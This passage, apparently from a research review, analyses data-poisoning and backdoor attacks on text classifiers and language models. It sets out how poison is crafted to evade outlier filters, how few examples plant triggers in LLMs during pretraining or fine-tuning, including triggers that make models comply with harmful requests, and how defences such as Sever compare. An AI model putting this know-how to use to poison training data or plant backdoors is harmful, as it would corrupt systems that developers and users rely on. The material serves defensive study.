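| Estimated with 30% poison | about 0 | 2.1 |

With the true centroids, the slab filter rates the poison as unusual as a typical favourable review with the wrong label. With centroids calculated from data containing 30% poison, it rates the poison as average. Steinhardt and colleagues found the same tilting in their attack on MNIST 1–7, and the sphere filter did not make up for it. With 3% poison, the distances barely change, which fits their finding that the dataset stayed safe with up to about 5% poison.

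A defender could avoid the problem by estimating the centroids from examples that someone has verified, but verification is unreliable too. *SAGE* (2026) reports that professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned examples with altered features and correct labels, which is close to chance. It also cites tests on CIFAR-10 in which none of five automatic criteria for selecting clean data was precise enough, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack. People would probably be better at spotting messages like the dictionary emails sent to SpamBayes, which look nothing like normal mail.

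### Five filters at a 3% share

With 3% poison, the centroids hardly move, so a filter fitted to the poisoned data might be good enough. Koh and colleagues tested this with five types of filter, each discarding 5% of each class. The attacker wanted to cause errors whichever filter the defender chose.

| Filter | What it discards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | Examples far from their class centroid | Honest texts also lie far out if they contain many rare words |
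| Slab | Examples far from their class centroid along the line between the centroids | It ignores differences in every other direction |
| Loss | Examples that a classifier trained on all the data fits badly | That classifier has already adapted to the poison |
| Nearest neighbours | Examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Poisoned examples can be each other's neighbours |
| Low rank | Examples that do not fit the dataset's main patterns | A large enough group of poisoned examples creates a pattern of its own |

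The attacks got past all five defenses. With 3% poisoned data, the error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB.

The sphere and slab filters fail mainly because they still allow a wide range of poisoned examples. The reviews that drop irrelevant words in favor of informative ones are an example. The other three filters are more sensitive to small groups of examples, and an attacker can exploit this sensitivity by making the poisoned examples resemble one another.

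A nearest-neighbour filter can score a message as unusual if it is far from the five messages closest to it. A single strange message is far from everything else in the training set, but if the set contains six identical copies, each copy has five neighbours at a distance of zero, so the filter scores them as the most normal messages in the set.

The low-rank filter finds combinations of words that account for most of the variation in the data, and discards messages that these combinations describe badly. A hundred similar strange messages influence which combinations it finds more than a hundred unrelated ones, which each vary in their own way and so have little influence. Because the similar messages all add to the same combination, the filter is more likely to treat that combination as part of the normal structure.

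The loss filter trains a classifier on all the data, then discards the examples with the highest loss. It works if the poisoned examples still have high loss after training, but training lowers their loss along with the rest. In the image experiments by Steinhardt and colleagues, the classifier fitted the poisoned examples almost perfectly except when they made up a small share of the data.

Loss can be equally unhelpful for finding poison in language models' training data. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes poison that trains a model to refuse certain requests. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-7B on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned. Discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would. They argue that a model learns to refuse more easily than it learns to write an answer, so the poisoned examples do not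 stand out.

### Why two distinct examples are enough

An attacker might seem to lose something by making the poison so uniform. Koh and colleagues prove that this is not the case for a two-class linear classifier trained with the hinge or logistic loss. Whatever an attacker can achieve with many different poisoned examples is also achievable with copies of just two, one for each label. (The best attack in the one-dimensional model also used at most two.)

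The reason is simplest for the hinge loss. Any example with a positive loss affects the weights in proportion to its feature values, however large the loss is. Ten such examples with the same label therefore have the same total effect as ten copies of their average, which also has a positive loss because its score is the average of their scores. Examples with zero loss have no effect, so the attacker can leave them out. Replacing the remaining poison under each label with copies of its average leaves the trained classifier unchanged.

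The argument works only if the average is in the allowed set. With the sphere and slab filters it always is, because any point between two points inside a sphere or slab is also inside it. But word counts must be whole numbers, and the average of several texts usually contains fractions. Attacks on text may therefore need groups of similar messages rather than exact copies, so removing exact duplicates, which many owners do anyway, is probably a weak defence.

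### What ignorance and computing time cost the attacker

In these experiments, the attacker knew the test data. Koh and colleagues repeated three versions of the attack on Enron without that knowledge:

| Error with test data known (%) | Error with test data unknown (%) | Share of added error lost |
|---|---|---|
| 23.7 | 19.0 | about 23% |
| 22.6 | 16.5 | about 31% |
| 18.3 | 10.9 | about 48% |

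The last column assumes a base error of 3%. Attackers who don't know the test data therefore do between a quarter and a half less damage. Even the weakest attack adds about 8 percentage points of error with 3% poison. But these attackers still knew the clean training data, and an outsider who had to guess that too would presumably do less damage.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle on datasets of this size. Depending on the version, the attacks took from 27 seconds to nearly five hours. But the time grows quickly with the size of the problem, and Koh and colleagues say one version is too slow for large datasets. Suya and colleagues found the leading attacks too slow to run on IMDB. A large vocabulary gives the attacker more options, but finding the best one takes more computing time.

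### How much a filter is worth

The strongest evidence for filters is that they stop attacks that were not designed to evade them. In experiments by Koh and colleagues, common filters defeated every existing attack tested, including simple label flipping. To get past a filter, an attacker has to coordinate the poisoned examples and know roughly what kinds of filter to expect, which rules out crude attacks and probably most vandals.

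Filters also partly limit well-designed attacks. Suya and colleagues compared the best attacks with and without the sphere and slab filters. On MNIST 1–7 with 10% poison, the filters reduced the final error from 8.9% to 3.4%. On Dogfish with 3% poison, they roughly halved the damage. On Enron, they reduced the error only from 34.8% to 28.8%.

These figures can be turned into a rough price. With the filters in place, 10% poison added 1.0 points of error on MNIST 1–7, which is less than the 2.4 points that 3% added without them. The filters therefore more than tripled the number of poisoned images needed for a given amount of damage. On Enron, 3% poison added 25.6 points with the filters and 31.9 without. If damage is proportional to the share, an attacker without a filter to evade could add 25.6 points with about 2.4% poison. The filters would then have raised the cost from about 100 messages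 to 124. (If the damage curve flattens as the share grows, the filters were worth more than that.)

The filters make the classifier less accurate even when nobody attacks, because they also discard useful examples. They raised the error on clean data from 1.2% to 2.4% on MNIST 1–7 and from 2.9% to 3.2% on Enron. The increase on Enron seems acceptable if the owner has any reason to expect an attack, but the filters provide very little protection there.

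### Why stronger regularisation can backfire

A defender might also try to limit the influence of poison by increasing regularisation, the penalty on large weights. This reduces how much any single example can change the classifier. But Koh and colleagues warn that it can make the classifier more vulnerable, because a heavily regularised classifier is less able to fit the small number of poisoned examples.

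It may seem odd that a defender would want to fit the poison. The classifier does the least harm when it can give the poisoned examples the labels they carry without changing its verdicts on anything else. Suppose that a group of poisoned messages contains one word that never appears in clean mail, along with six common words, and that fitting the group means raising its score by 6. If all seven weights start at zero, training has two simple options:

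- It can give the unique word a weight of 6. This adds 36 to the sum of squared weights and has no effect on clean mail.
- It can give each of the six common words a weight of 1. This adds only 6 to the sum, but it changes the score of every clean message that contains those words.

Strengthening the penalty increasingly favours the option that damages clean mail. Strong regularisation also shrinks the weights in general, so a small shift in the boundary can cause more mistakes. The best setting for clean data therefore isn't necessarily too weak for poisoned data. Defenders still have reason to use regularisation, since without it a classifier may overfit both clean and poisoned data.

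### Filtering by the pull on the weights

If resembling one another helps poisoned examples look normal, a filter could search for that resemblance. In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) proposed a filter based on how each example would change the classifier's weights. They reason that a small group of examples can change the classifier only if they shift the weights strongly and in a consistent direction.

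Their method, also called Sever, works in rounds:

1. Train a classifier on the current data.
2. Calculate each example's pull on the weights, minus the average pull.
3. Find the direction in which these pulls vary most.
4. Discard the examples with the strongest pull along that direction, and start again.

Copies of the same poisoned example are hard for a nearest-neighbour filter to detect, but Sever can detect them more easily because their gradients add up along one direction.

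Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on Enron against 96 settings of the attack developed by Koh and colleagues. With 1% of the data poisoned, the worst-case error was 7.3% for Sever and 13.4% to 20.5% for the competing methods, which included filters based on loss and on distance from the centroid.

When 3% of the training data was poisoned, Sever kept the error at or below 7% for 42 of the 48 attacks tested, but the error reached as high as 13.5% on the other six. In those six, the filter missed some poisoned messages because the classifier already gave them their intended labels, so they had zero loss and no influence on training. Once the filter had removed the other poisoned messages, the classifier stopped giving the remaining ones their intended labels, and their influence became detectable. Sever had stopped after two rounds of filtering. With a third round, the error was at most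 7.4% on all six attacks.

This is the best result for any filter on Enron, and far below the 24% that Koh and colleagues achieved against the five filters they tested. It is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers added the third round after seeing which attacks succeeded, and set the number of discarded examples using the true poison share, which a real defender wouldn't know. The attack was also designed to evade other filters, although the researchers picked the settings that hurt Sever most.

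The number of discarded examples matters because an attacker can put all the poison in the smaller class. Enron's training set contains about 1,240 spam messages, so if all 124 poisoned messages carried the spam label, they would make up 9% of that class. A filter that discards 5% of each class would leave at least 56 of them, even if it ranked every message perfectly. Diakonikolas and colleagues allowed for this by discarding about 10% of each class when the poison share was 3%, and they let the competing filters discard as many.

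There is also a theoretical reason to expect Sever to do better on text. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that simple outlier removal tolerates only a share of poison on the order of 1/√d, where d is the number of features. Ignoring constants, that is 1.4% for Enron's 5,116 words and 0.3% for IMDB's 89,527. Sever's error guarantee does not worsen as the number of features grows, provided that the pulls of clean examples do not vary too much in any direction. It is unclear whether large text collections meet this condition, and the experiments included only one text dataset.

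A poor filter can also be worse than none. On a drug-discovery task, where the model predicts a number instead of a class, most of the competing filters increased the error because they discarded mainly good data, which gave the remaining poison more influence.

### Attackers who adapt to newer filters

Few of the newer filters have been tested against attackers who know how the filter works, and most of those tests do not involve text classifiers. The closest test is probably in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which presents a defence for models that summarise text. Its filter looks for training examples with unusual influence on the model. With 10% of the data poisoned, the filter normally caught 90.4% of the poisoned examples. It caught 73.8% when the attacker spread them evenly across the range of influence.

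An attacker has to submit about ten poisoned examples for each one that gets past the normal filter, or about four after adapting to it. Even four is considerably more than the attacker would need without the filter, and the surviving examples may do less harm because many of them have little influence. A separate check of the trained models still detected every poisoned one, by a fairly narrow margin.

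*TraceGuard* (2026) filters pairs of images and captions by looking for patterns that a group of poisoned examples would have to share. It suppressed various attacks across 19 configurations and kept much more clean data than some competing defences. It does not need the poison share to decide how much to discard, whereas the experiments with Sever relied on the true share. But *TraceGuard* lists adaptive attacks as a remaining limitation, along with the removal of good examples from datasets that contain no poison.

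*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a poisoning attack on language models that survived 11 defences applied to the training data. It also reports that defenders could not filter out the poison even when they knew exactly how it had entered the dataset.

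## Why do attacks on one phrase need so few examples?

An attack on one phrase, such as the one that made SpamBayes treat rare words as signs of spam, has to outweigh only the clean examples that contain the phrase. If the phrase is rare, there may be hardly any. An indiscriminate attack needs more poisoned examples because it has to outweigh clean examples of every kind.

### Four examples against any number of clean ones

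Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a review "favourable" whenever it contains a certain nonsense word. The attacker adds the word to some unfavourable reviews and submits them with the label "favourable". Without the word, each of these reviews scores −2, which corresponds to a 12% probability of being favourable.

Hold all the other weights fixed, so that training chooses only the trigger word's weight, w. With k poisoned reviews, the part of the training objective that depends on w is

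k × ln(1 + e^(−(w − 2))) + w²/2

The first term is the logistic loss on the poisoned reviews, and the second is the regularisation penalty. The clean reviews don't appear at all, because none of them contains the word and their scores are the same whatever w is. Training settles where the poisoned reviews' upward pull on the weight equals the penalty's downward pull:

k / (1 + e^(w − 2)) = w, or k = w(1 + e^(w − 2))

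A weight of 2 cancels the score of −2 and makes the two labels equally likely. Reaching that weight takes 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 poisoned reviews.

| Poisoned reviews | Weight of the trigger word | Probability of "favourable" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 23% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.9 | 71% |
| 34 | 4.0 | 88% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 95% |

The table is the same for a thousand clean reviews or ten million. Adding more poisoned reviews has diminishing returns because each one affects the classifier less as the classifier learns to fit it. Reaching 99% would take about 660 poisoned reviews.

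Changing the weight of a common word takes many more poisoned reviews. Suppose that n clean reviews contain the word, half of them favourable and half unfavourable, and that the other words in each review add up to +2 if it is favourable and −2 if it is unfavourable. As the word's weight rises, the classifier does worse on the unfavourable reviews, so training on them pushes the weight back down. Raising the weight to 2 takes about 4 + 0.48n poisoned reviews, which is 9 if ten clean reviews contain the word and 486 if a thousand do.

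Two theoretical papers generalise this beyond single words. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) proves that the best direction for a trigger is the one in which clean data vary least, and that if they don't vary at all in some direction, even an arbitrarily weak trigger can work. Flynn and colleagues reached the same conclusion about direction for their linear model. They explain that the classifier has little signal in that direction to counteract the trigger.

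In real training, weights other than the trigger's can also change, so clean examples without the trigger still have some influence. They keep those other weights from changing much, which leaves the trigger as the easiest way to fit the poisoned examples. This may partly explain why *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), which fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on poisoned data, found that adding clean data can make the poison more effective.

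### When the dataset's size does matter

The count stays at four only because the example adds the penalty to the summed loss. Many developers average the loss over all N training examples instead. If they keep the penalty fixed at λw²/2, the condition becomes

k = λN × w(1 + e^(w − 2))

With λ = 0.001, the number of poisoned reviews needed for even odds is:

| Training examples | Summed loss | Averaged loss |
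|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 400 |
| 10 million | 4 | 40,000 |

With the averaged loss, the attacker needs a constant share of 0.4%. The penalty then grows in step with the dataset, while the evidence for the trigger does not. Developers who tune the penalty on held-out data would usually pick a smaller λ for a larger dataset, so real linear classifiers probably fall somewhere between the two columns. (Whether large language models behave more like the first column or the second is a separate, empirical question.)

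Whether the loss is summed or averaged also affects what researchers can prove. Flynn and colleagues average the loss and measure poison as a share of the training data. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) sums the loss and proves that a single poisoned example can be enough. If the trigger lies in a direction in which the clean data have no component, the example only has to be stronger than 1/√C, where C is the constant that multiplies the summed loss. With an averaged loss, C equals 1/(λN), so the required strength grows with the square root of the dataset's size, N.

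Peinemann and colleagues also prove that such an attack leaves a linear classifier's predictions on clean data unchanged. They checked this by adding a feature that was zero in every clean example, and found no difference between the clean and poisoned models on 100 test examples.

In the researchers' experiments, one example was enough to backdoor classifiers on several datasets, including Spambase, which records word frequencies in e-mail. But a strong trigger can require a very unusual text. The proof assumes the attacker can scale up the trigger until it outweighs everything else in the input. That isn't possible if the classifier records only whether a word is present. The researchers also don't examine whether a filter would notice the example.

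A stronger trigger in training is not always better for the attacker. Flynn and colleagues prove that, when the trigger's strength at test time is fixed, success rises with training strength up to a point and then declines. Likewise, in the worked example, if each poisoned review contains the trigger word three times but the reviews to be misjudged contain it once, four poisoned reviews bring the probability to only 34% instead of 50%, because a smaller weight is enough to fit them. Early in training, though, this repetition makes the weight grow three times as fast. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, relied on this early effect and favoured examples that mention the phrase several times. Repetition may therefore suit brief fine-tuning better than training to convergence.

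### Poison that never mentions the phrase

A trigger can also be a phrase that honest people write. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the neural network RoBERTa on 67,439 labelled sentences and sentence fragments from film reviews. They chose three phrases, including the film title "James Bond: No Time to Die". For each phrase, they took 100 negative sentences, made the phrase the subject of each, and counted how many the classifier labelled positive.

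With 50 poisoned examples that contained the phrase, or 0.07% of the training set, the attack's success rate was 100% for all three phrases. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8% to 94.7%.

An owner who notices a problem with one film title can search the training data for that title. Wallace and colleagues therefore also tested poisoned examples that shared no words with the phrase. With fifty of these, the attack on the film title succeeded 49% of the time, and the rate varied between phrases.

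Concealed examples, which do not contain the targeted phrase, would not work against a linear bag-of-words classifier, because a text cannot change the weight of a word it does not contain. In a neural network, different words share internal features, so training on one text can change the response to another. Wallace and colleagues found that many of the concealed examples were further from the targeted sentences in the network's representation than ordinary training examples were, so the attack cannot work only because the network represents the concealed examples and the targeted sentences almost identically.

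Concealing the poison examples made them hard to find. Many were not fluent English, so the researchers ranked 6,970 training examples by how improbable they were according to a language model. The top 622 included only 18 of the 50 poison examples. Ranking by similarity to the misclassified sentences uncovered 42, but only after 1,555 inspections, and an owner could use this method only after learning which phrase was affected.

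### Wrong labels are cheaper than right ones

The attacker in the worked example mislabels unfavourable reviews. Someone who controls the text but not the label has to add the trigger to reviews that deserve the label "favourable". If a review scores m without the trigger, the number needed to reach a weight of w becomes

k = w(1 + e^(w + m))

| Reviews that receive the trigger | Score without it | Needed for even odds | Needed for 88% |
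|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable, with the wrong label | −2 | 4 | 34 |
| Clearly favourable | +2 | 111 | 1,618 |
| Mildly favourable | 0 | 17 | 222 |
| Favourable, but misread by the classifier | −2 | 4 | 34 |

(The last two columns refer to the verdict on an unfavourable review that scores −2 before the attacker adds the trigger.)

A clearly favourable review has little effect because the classifier can already predict its label. In this case, clean-label poisoning needs 28 times as many examples as label flipping at even odds, and 48 times as many at 88%.

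In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, Gupta and Krishna (2023) planted a rare trigger word in the training data of BERT classifiers. They reported that the clean-label attack usually needs eight to ten times as many examples as label flipping. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews, label flipping reached a 100% success rate with fewer than 300 examples, while the clean-label attack needed almost 3,000. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the clean-label attack needed about 1,500.

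Label flipping took fewer than 300 examples on both datasets, although MNLI's training set is more than six times as large as SST-2's (392,702 examples against 60,614). The summed-loss version of the example would predict this, but the tasks differ too much for the result to be strong evidence.

The table also suggests that a clean-label attacker can use fewer examples by choosing correctly labelled texts that the classifier misclassifies, since these have the same effect as mislabelled ones. Gupta and Krishna slightly reworded favourable texts so that a separate model classified them as unfavourable. With these texts, the clean-label attack needed only about a fifth as many poisoned examples.

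In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) used a substitute model to find the texts whose labels it rated least likely, then added triggers to those texts without rewording them. With 2% of the training data poisoned, choosing texts this way raised the average success rate from 42% with randomly chosen texts to 68%, across 48 combinations of classifier, dataset and trigger.

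Part of that improvement is probably an artefact. In six of the 48 combinations, random selection had a success rate of exactly 0%, and accuracy on clean text was 86.0% in five of them and 49.9% in the other. Those classifiers most likely failed to train and gave every text the same label. Without these six, random selection averages 48% and chosen texts still average 68%.

The lowest count comes from *Efficient Trigger Word Insertion* by Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023). With ten mislabelled examples, they achieved success rates of 90% on SST-2 and 97% on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. They chose both the examples and the trigger word by optimisation, and the best trigger words were already associated with the attacker's label. They used "stunning" to get reviews classified as positive and "WNBA", a basketball league, to get articles classified as sport. Before any poisoning,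 adding such words to a text raised the success rate by about 28 percentage points on SST-2 and 15 on AG News. The ten examples therefore strengthened an existing association, and ten would probably not be enough for a neutral word.

Even with this optimisation, attacks with correct labels still needed about ten times as many poisoned examples as attacks with wrong labels. Zeng and colleagues had to poison 3% of SST-2's positive examples, or roughly a hundred texts, to reach 93% with a clean-label attack.

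### The price of concealment

Attackers can hide the label, the phrase or the trigger to avoid notice, but hiding any of them usually requires more poisoned examples. In a translation experiment by Wallace and colleagues, the attack worked every time with more than 30 poisoned examples that included the target phrase, but only just over 40% of the time with up to 150 examples that avoided the phrase's key words.

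A trigger that varies from text to text is harder to spot than a fixed one, but also harder for the classifier to learn. Gupta and Krishna found that such a trigger needed around 1,000 examples, almost three times as many as a fixed word. Varying a trigger's position can also make an attack less effective. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) found in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* that a three-word trigger succeeded 99% of the time when it always came at the end of the text, and 64% of the time when it came at random places that drew less attention.

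Some triggers involve no fixed words at all. Kirci and Gursoy compared a rare word and a fixed sentence with two subtler triggers, a particular sentence structure and a biblical style of writing. The table shows average success rates over their four classifiers with 2% poison and the least believable texts:

| Trigger | Long reviews (IMDB) | Short texts (SST-2 and hate speech) |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 62% | 96% |
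| Fixed sentence | 61% | 90% |
| Sentence structure | 92% | 36% |
| Biblical style | 94% | 29% |

On short texts, the subtler triggers worked far less well than the obvious ones, and adding more poisoned examples only partly helped. When Kirci and Gursoy raised the poisoned share of the hate speech data from 0.5% to 10%, the success rate of the style trigger rose from zero to about 60%. On long reviews, the subtler triggers worked better than the obvious ones, probably because style runs through every sentence of a 234-word review, while a rare word is easy to miss.

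An earlier attack by Chan, Tay and colleagues (2020), in *Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder*, used a generative model to blend the trigger into natural-looking sentences. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on BERT with 1% of the data poisoned. In a dataset the size of MNLI, 1% would be almost 4,000 examples, compared with fewer than 300 for Gupta and Krishna's rare word.

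The extra examples can also make the attack obvious to the classifier's owner. On the Enron dataset, Gupta and Krishna's basic clean-label attack needed more than 10,000 examples, all labeled "not spam". This unbalanced the classes so badly that accuracy fell from 99.4% to 52.5%.

### Retests on newer models

Attacks whose poisoned examples contain the target phrase have also worked on larger language models. Wan and colleagues used "James Bond" again, with models of up to 11 billion parameters that were fine-tuned to follow written instructions. They spread between 20 and 400 mislabelled examples over five of the ten training tasks, then tested the models on 13 tasks they had not been trained on. The 3-billion and 11-billion-parameter models misclassified nearly 100% of negative texts that mentioned James Bond, without losing accuracy on other text. Larger size did not protect the models,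 since with 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of these mistakes as one with 770 million.

However, the 100 poisoned examples were roughly 2% of a training set of only about 5,000, a much higher share than in the 2020 experiment. The share was also high in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which uses a trigger based on position instead of particular words. Its main tests on AG News and MNLI combined 300 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones, and the attack still worked with 90.

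The evidence for clean-label attacks on newer models is weaker. Raghuram and colleagues reached 99% success with 181 correctly labelled examples, but most of their experiments used a model with only 80 million parameters. They report similar trends for one with 780 million. Their three-word triggers also had to be nearly complete, since a single word succeeded only 21% of the time.

The attacks that need the fewest poisoned examples and are best hidden have been tested the least. Zeng and colleagues used only BERT models for the ten-example result, and Kirci and Gursoy leave large language models to future work. No published study seems to have retested, on a current language model, the attack by Wallace and colleagues in which the poisoned examples leave out the target phrase.

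## Does an attacker need a share of the data or a fixed number of examples?

An indiscriminate attack has to outweigh all the clean evidence, so it seems to need a share of the training data. An attacker would have to add 3 million reviews to 100 million clean ones to match the 3% share used on IMDB. A backdoor with a rare trigger might need no more poisoned examples in a large dataset than in a small one.

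Early evidence for a fixed count came from models that learn to match images with captions. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) found that 300 poisoned examples worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million, although their share of the data fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned examples, the backdoor stayed effective until the dataset reached about a million examples and then weakened. Dilution may therefore still weaken an attack that uses close to the minimum number of poisoned examples.

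### 250 documents in models of four sizes

Language models first learn from a huge collection of mostly web text, in a stage called pretraining. Earlier research on poisoning this stage assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so this assumption made them look harder to poison.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that an attacker needs to control a share of the data by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model normally trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger and a run of random tokens, and was meant to make the model produce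 gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. If the attack had required the same share of each model's training text, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model.

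Souly and colleagues increased model size and dataset size together. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might have offset the dilution of the poisoned examples. So the researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. These runs cover only a fourfold range of dataset sizes, but their fine-tuning experiments cover a hundredfold range.

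### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

In one of these experiments, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on English questions and answers, and added questions that contained a trigger and had German answers. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the model switch to German more than 80% of the time. The required share therefore fell from at least 5% in the smallest dataset to at most 0.09% in the largest.

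In another experiment, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. But each dataset contained as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, so only the harmless instruction data grew. The result therefore doesn't show whether more refusals would have protected the model. The language-switching experiment is stronger evidence on this point because its clean questions were the same kind as the poisoned ones.

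The required count may still grow very slowly with the dataset. For the language-switching backdoor, Souly and colleagues fitted the formula

success rate = (2/N)^(0.9^k)

where N is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. Under this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about five to the count needed for any given success rate. The formula is less reliable for the count itself. It implies that about 32 poisoned examples give 80% success in the smallest dataset, whereas the actual runs needed at least 50. Souly and colleagues also warn that small changes to the data could produce a different formula.

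The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, had a much larger effect. With 1,000 training examples, reducing it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that a few dozen examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a fine-tuned safety classifier at every training-set size tested. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found, in a small open model, that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but the threshold was roughly 750 to 1,000 examples. The number needed therefore seems to depend far more on the planted behaviour and the training method than on the size of the dataset.

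### What the count does not predict

Souly and colleagues tested whether a model learns a backdoor, but they leave open whether the backdoor would survive the further training that developers normally do before release. Some of their smaller tests suggest it might not. Continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor in another model, Pythia. Fine-tuning poisoned versions of GPT-3.5 on 100 examples of the correct behaviour reduced the attack's success rate to below 30%.

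An attack's success also depends on the order of the examples. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero. This is less of a problem for an attacker whose examples are scattered at random.

The behaviours were also simple. Souly and colleagues do not know whether more complicated ones, such as taking a harmful action only in a particular situation, would require more examples. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to much larger models is an extrapolation.

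### Why dataset size can drop out

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) had already given a theoretical reason to expect a fixed count. The paper considers a learner that picks a classifier with as few training errors as possible. It assumes that some features are always zero in clean data and that the trigger activates one of them. The learner can then fit both the clean and the poisoned examples perfectly, so ignoring the poison would not reduce its training errors, however much clean data there is.

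Under these conditions, the attack succeeds with high probability if the poison count is at least a constant times

(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / permitted failure rate

The VC dimension measures how flexible the set of possible classifiers is, and is d + 1 for a linear classifier with d features. The permitted failure rate is the share of texts containing the trigger on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the chance that the whole attack fails. The number of clean examples does not appear in the expression, which explains why the number of poisoned examples needed can stay fixed as the dataset grows. But for a linear classifier with 5,000 word features and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the expression comes to about 50,000, far more than attackers need in practice, so the theorem does not explain why as few as 250 can be enough.

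If the trigger overlaps even slightly with clean data, dataset size can matter again. For their one-example attack on linear classifiers, Peinemann and colleagues then require a poisoned feature vector longer than roughly

number of clean examples × largest overlap × length of the longest clean vector

The overlap here is the cosine of the angle between the trigger's direction and a clean example. With an overlap of 0.01, the attacker still needs only one poisoned example, but it has to be about 100 times as long as the longest clean one in a dataset of 10,000, and 10,000 times as long in a dataset of a million.

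As clean data dilutes the poison, the trigger seems to need less strengthening against a neural network than against a linear classifier. In Seddik and Seddik's model, the required trigger strength grows with the square root of the dilution for a linear classifier, but only with the fourth root for a network that learns its own features. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, the poison share fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model to the largest. Under the theory, the trigger would have to become 4.7 times as strong for a linear classifier and 2.2 times as strong for the network. Souly and colleagues did not strengthen it at all, so the theory explains only part of what they found.

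### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The Lethal Dose Conjecture, by contrast, seems to imply that an attacker needs a share of the data. It limits the tolerable number of poisoned examples to about N/n, where N is the size of the dataset and n is the number of clean examples the most efficient learner needs. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) formally states this limit up to a constant factor that does not depend on N or n, and allows the attacker to remove examples as well as insert them.

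The reasoning is that a learner needs n examples to learn the task. If N/n of the N examples are poisoned, a random sample of n will contain one poisoned example on average, so the learner can't rely on getting a clean sample. Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for several simplified problems, including one in which each class follows a normal distribution, but it remains unproved in general.

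If n is 100, the limit is about 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of 10,000 and about 100,000 in a dataset of ten million, or 1% of the data in each case. Under the conjecture, the limit for any given text is therefore a share of the data, 1/n, much like the budget for an indiscriminate attack.

This looks incompatible with the fine-tuning results. If 50 poisoned examples are just enough to defeat a model trained on 1,000 examples, proportional scaling would require 5,000 for a model trained on 100,000, but the attack on GPT-3.5 needed at most 90.

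### Is there really a conflict?

The conjecture limits how many poisoned examples the best possible defence can tolerate, and ordinary training can tolerate far fewer without contradicting it. Wang and colleagues show that a defender could come close to the limit by splitting the data into separate parts, training one model on each, and taking a majority vote. Suppose a model needs 1,000 examples to classify a text correctly. With 100,000 examples, the defender can train 100 models. Each poisoned example affects only one model, so if they all agree at first, the attacker has to corrupt about 50 of them. With ten million examples, the defender can train 10,000 models, and the attacker has to corrupt about 5,000.

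Ordinary training instead fits a single model to all the examples and never uses the large clean majority to outvote a few strange ones. This difference is probably enough to explain how 90 poisoned examples can defeat ordinary training on a dataset where a better method could tolerate many more.

A further explanation is that clean data contain little or no information about the trigger. Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for several problems, including one with m unrelated inputs whose labels the learner can only memorise. Here n is proportional to m, so the tolerable number of poisoned examples is proportional to N/m, the average number of clean copies of each input.

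Applied loosely to phrases, this suggests that what counts is how many clean texts contain the phrase. A phrase that occurs in one text in 100,000 appears in about ten of a million texts and in 1,000 of 100 million. An invented trigger appears in none of them, however large the dataset is. (Strictly, the conjecture takes the correct label from the distribution of clean data, so it does not cover texts that never occur there.)

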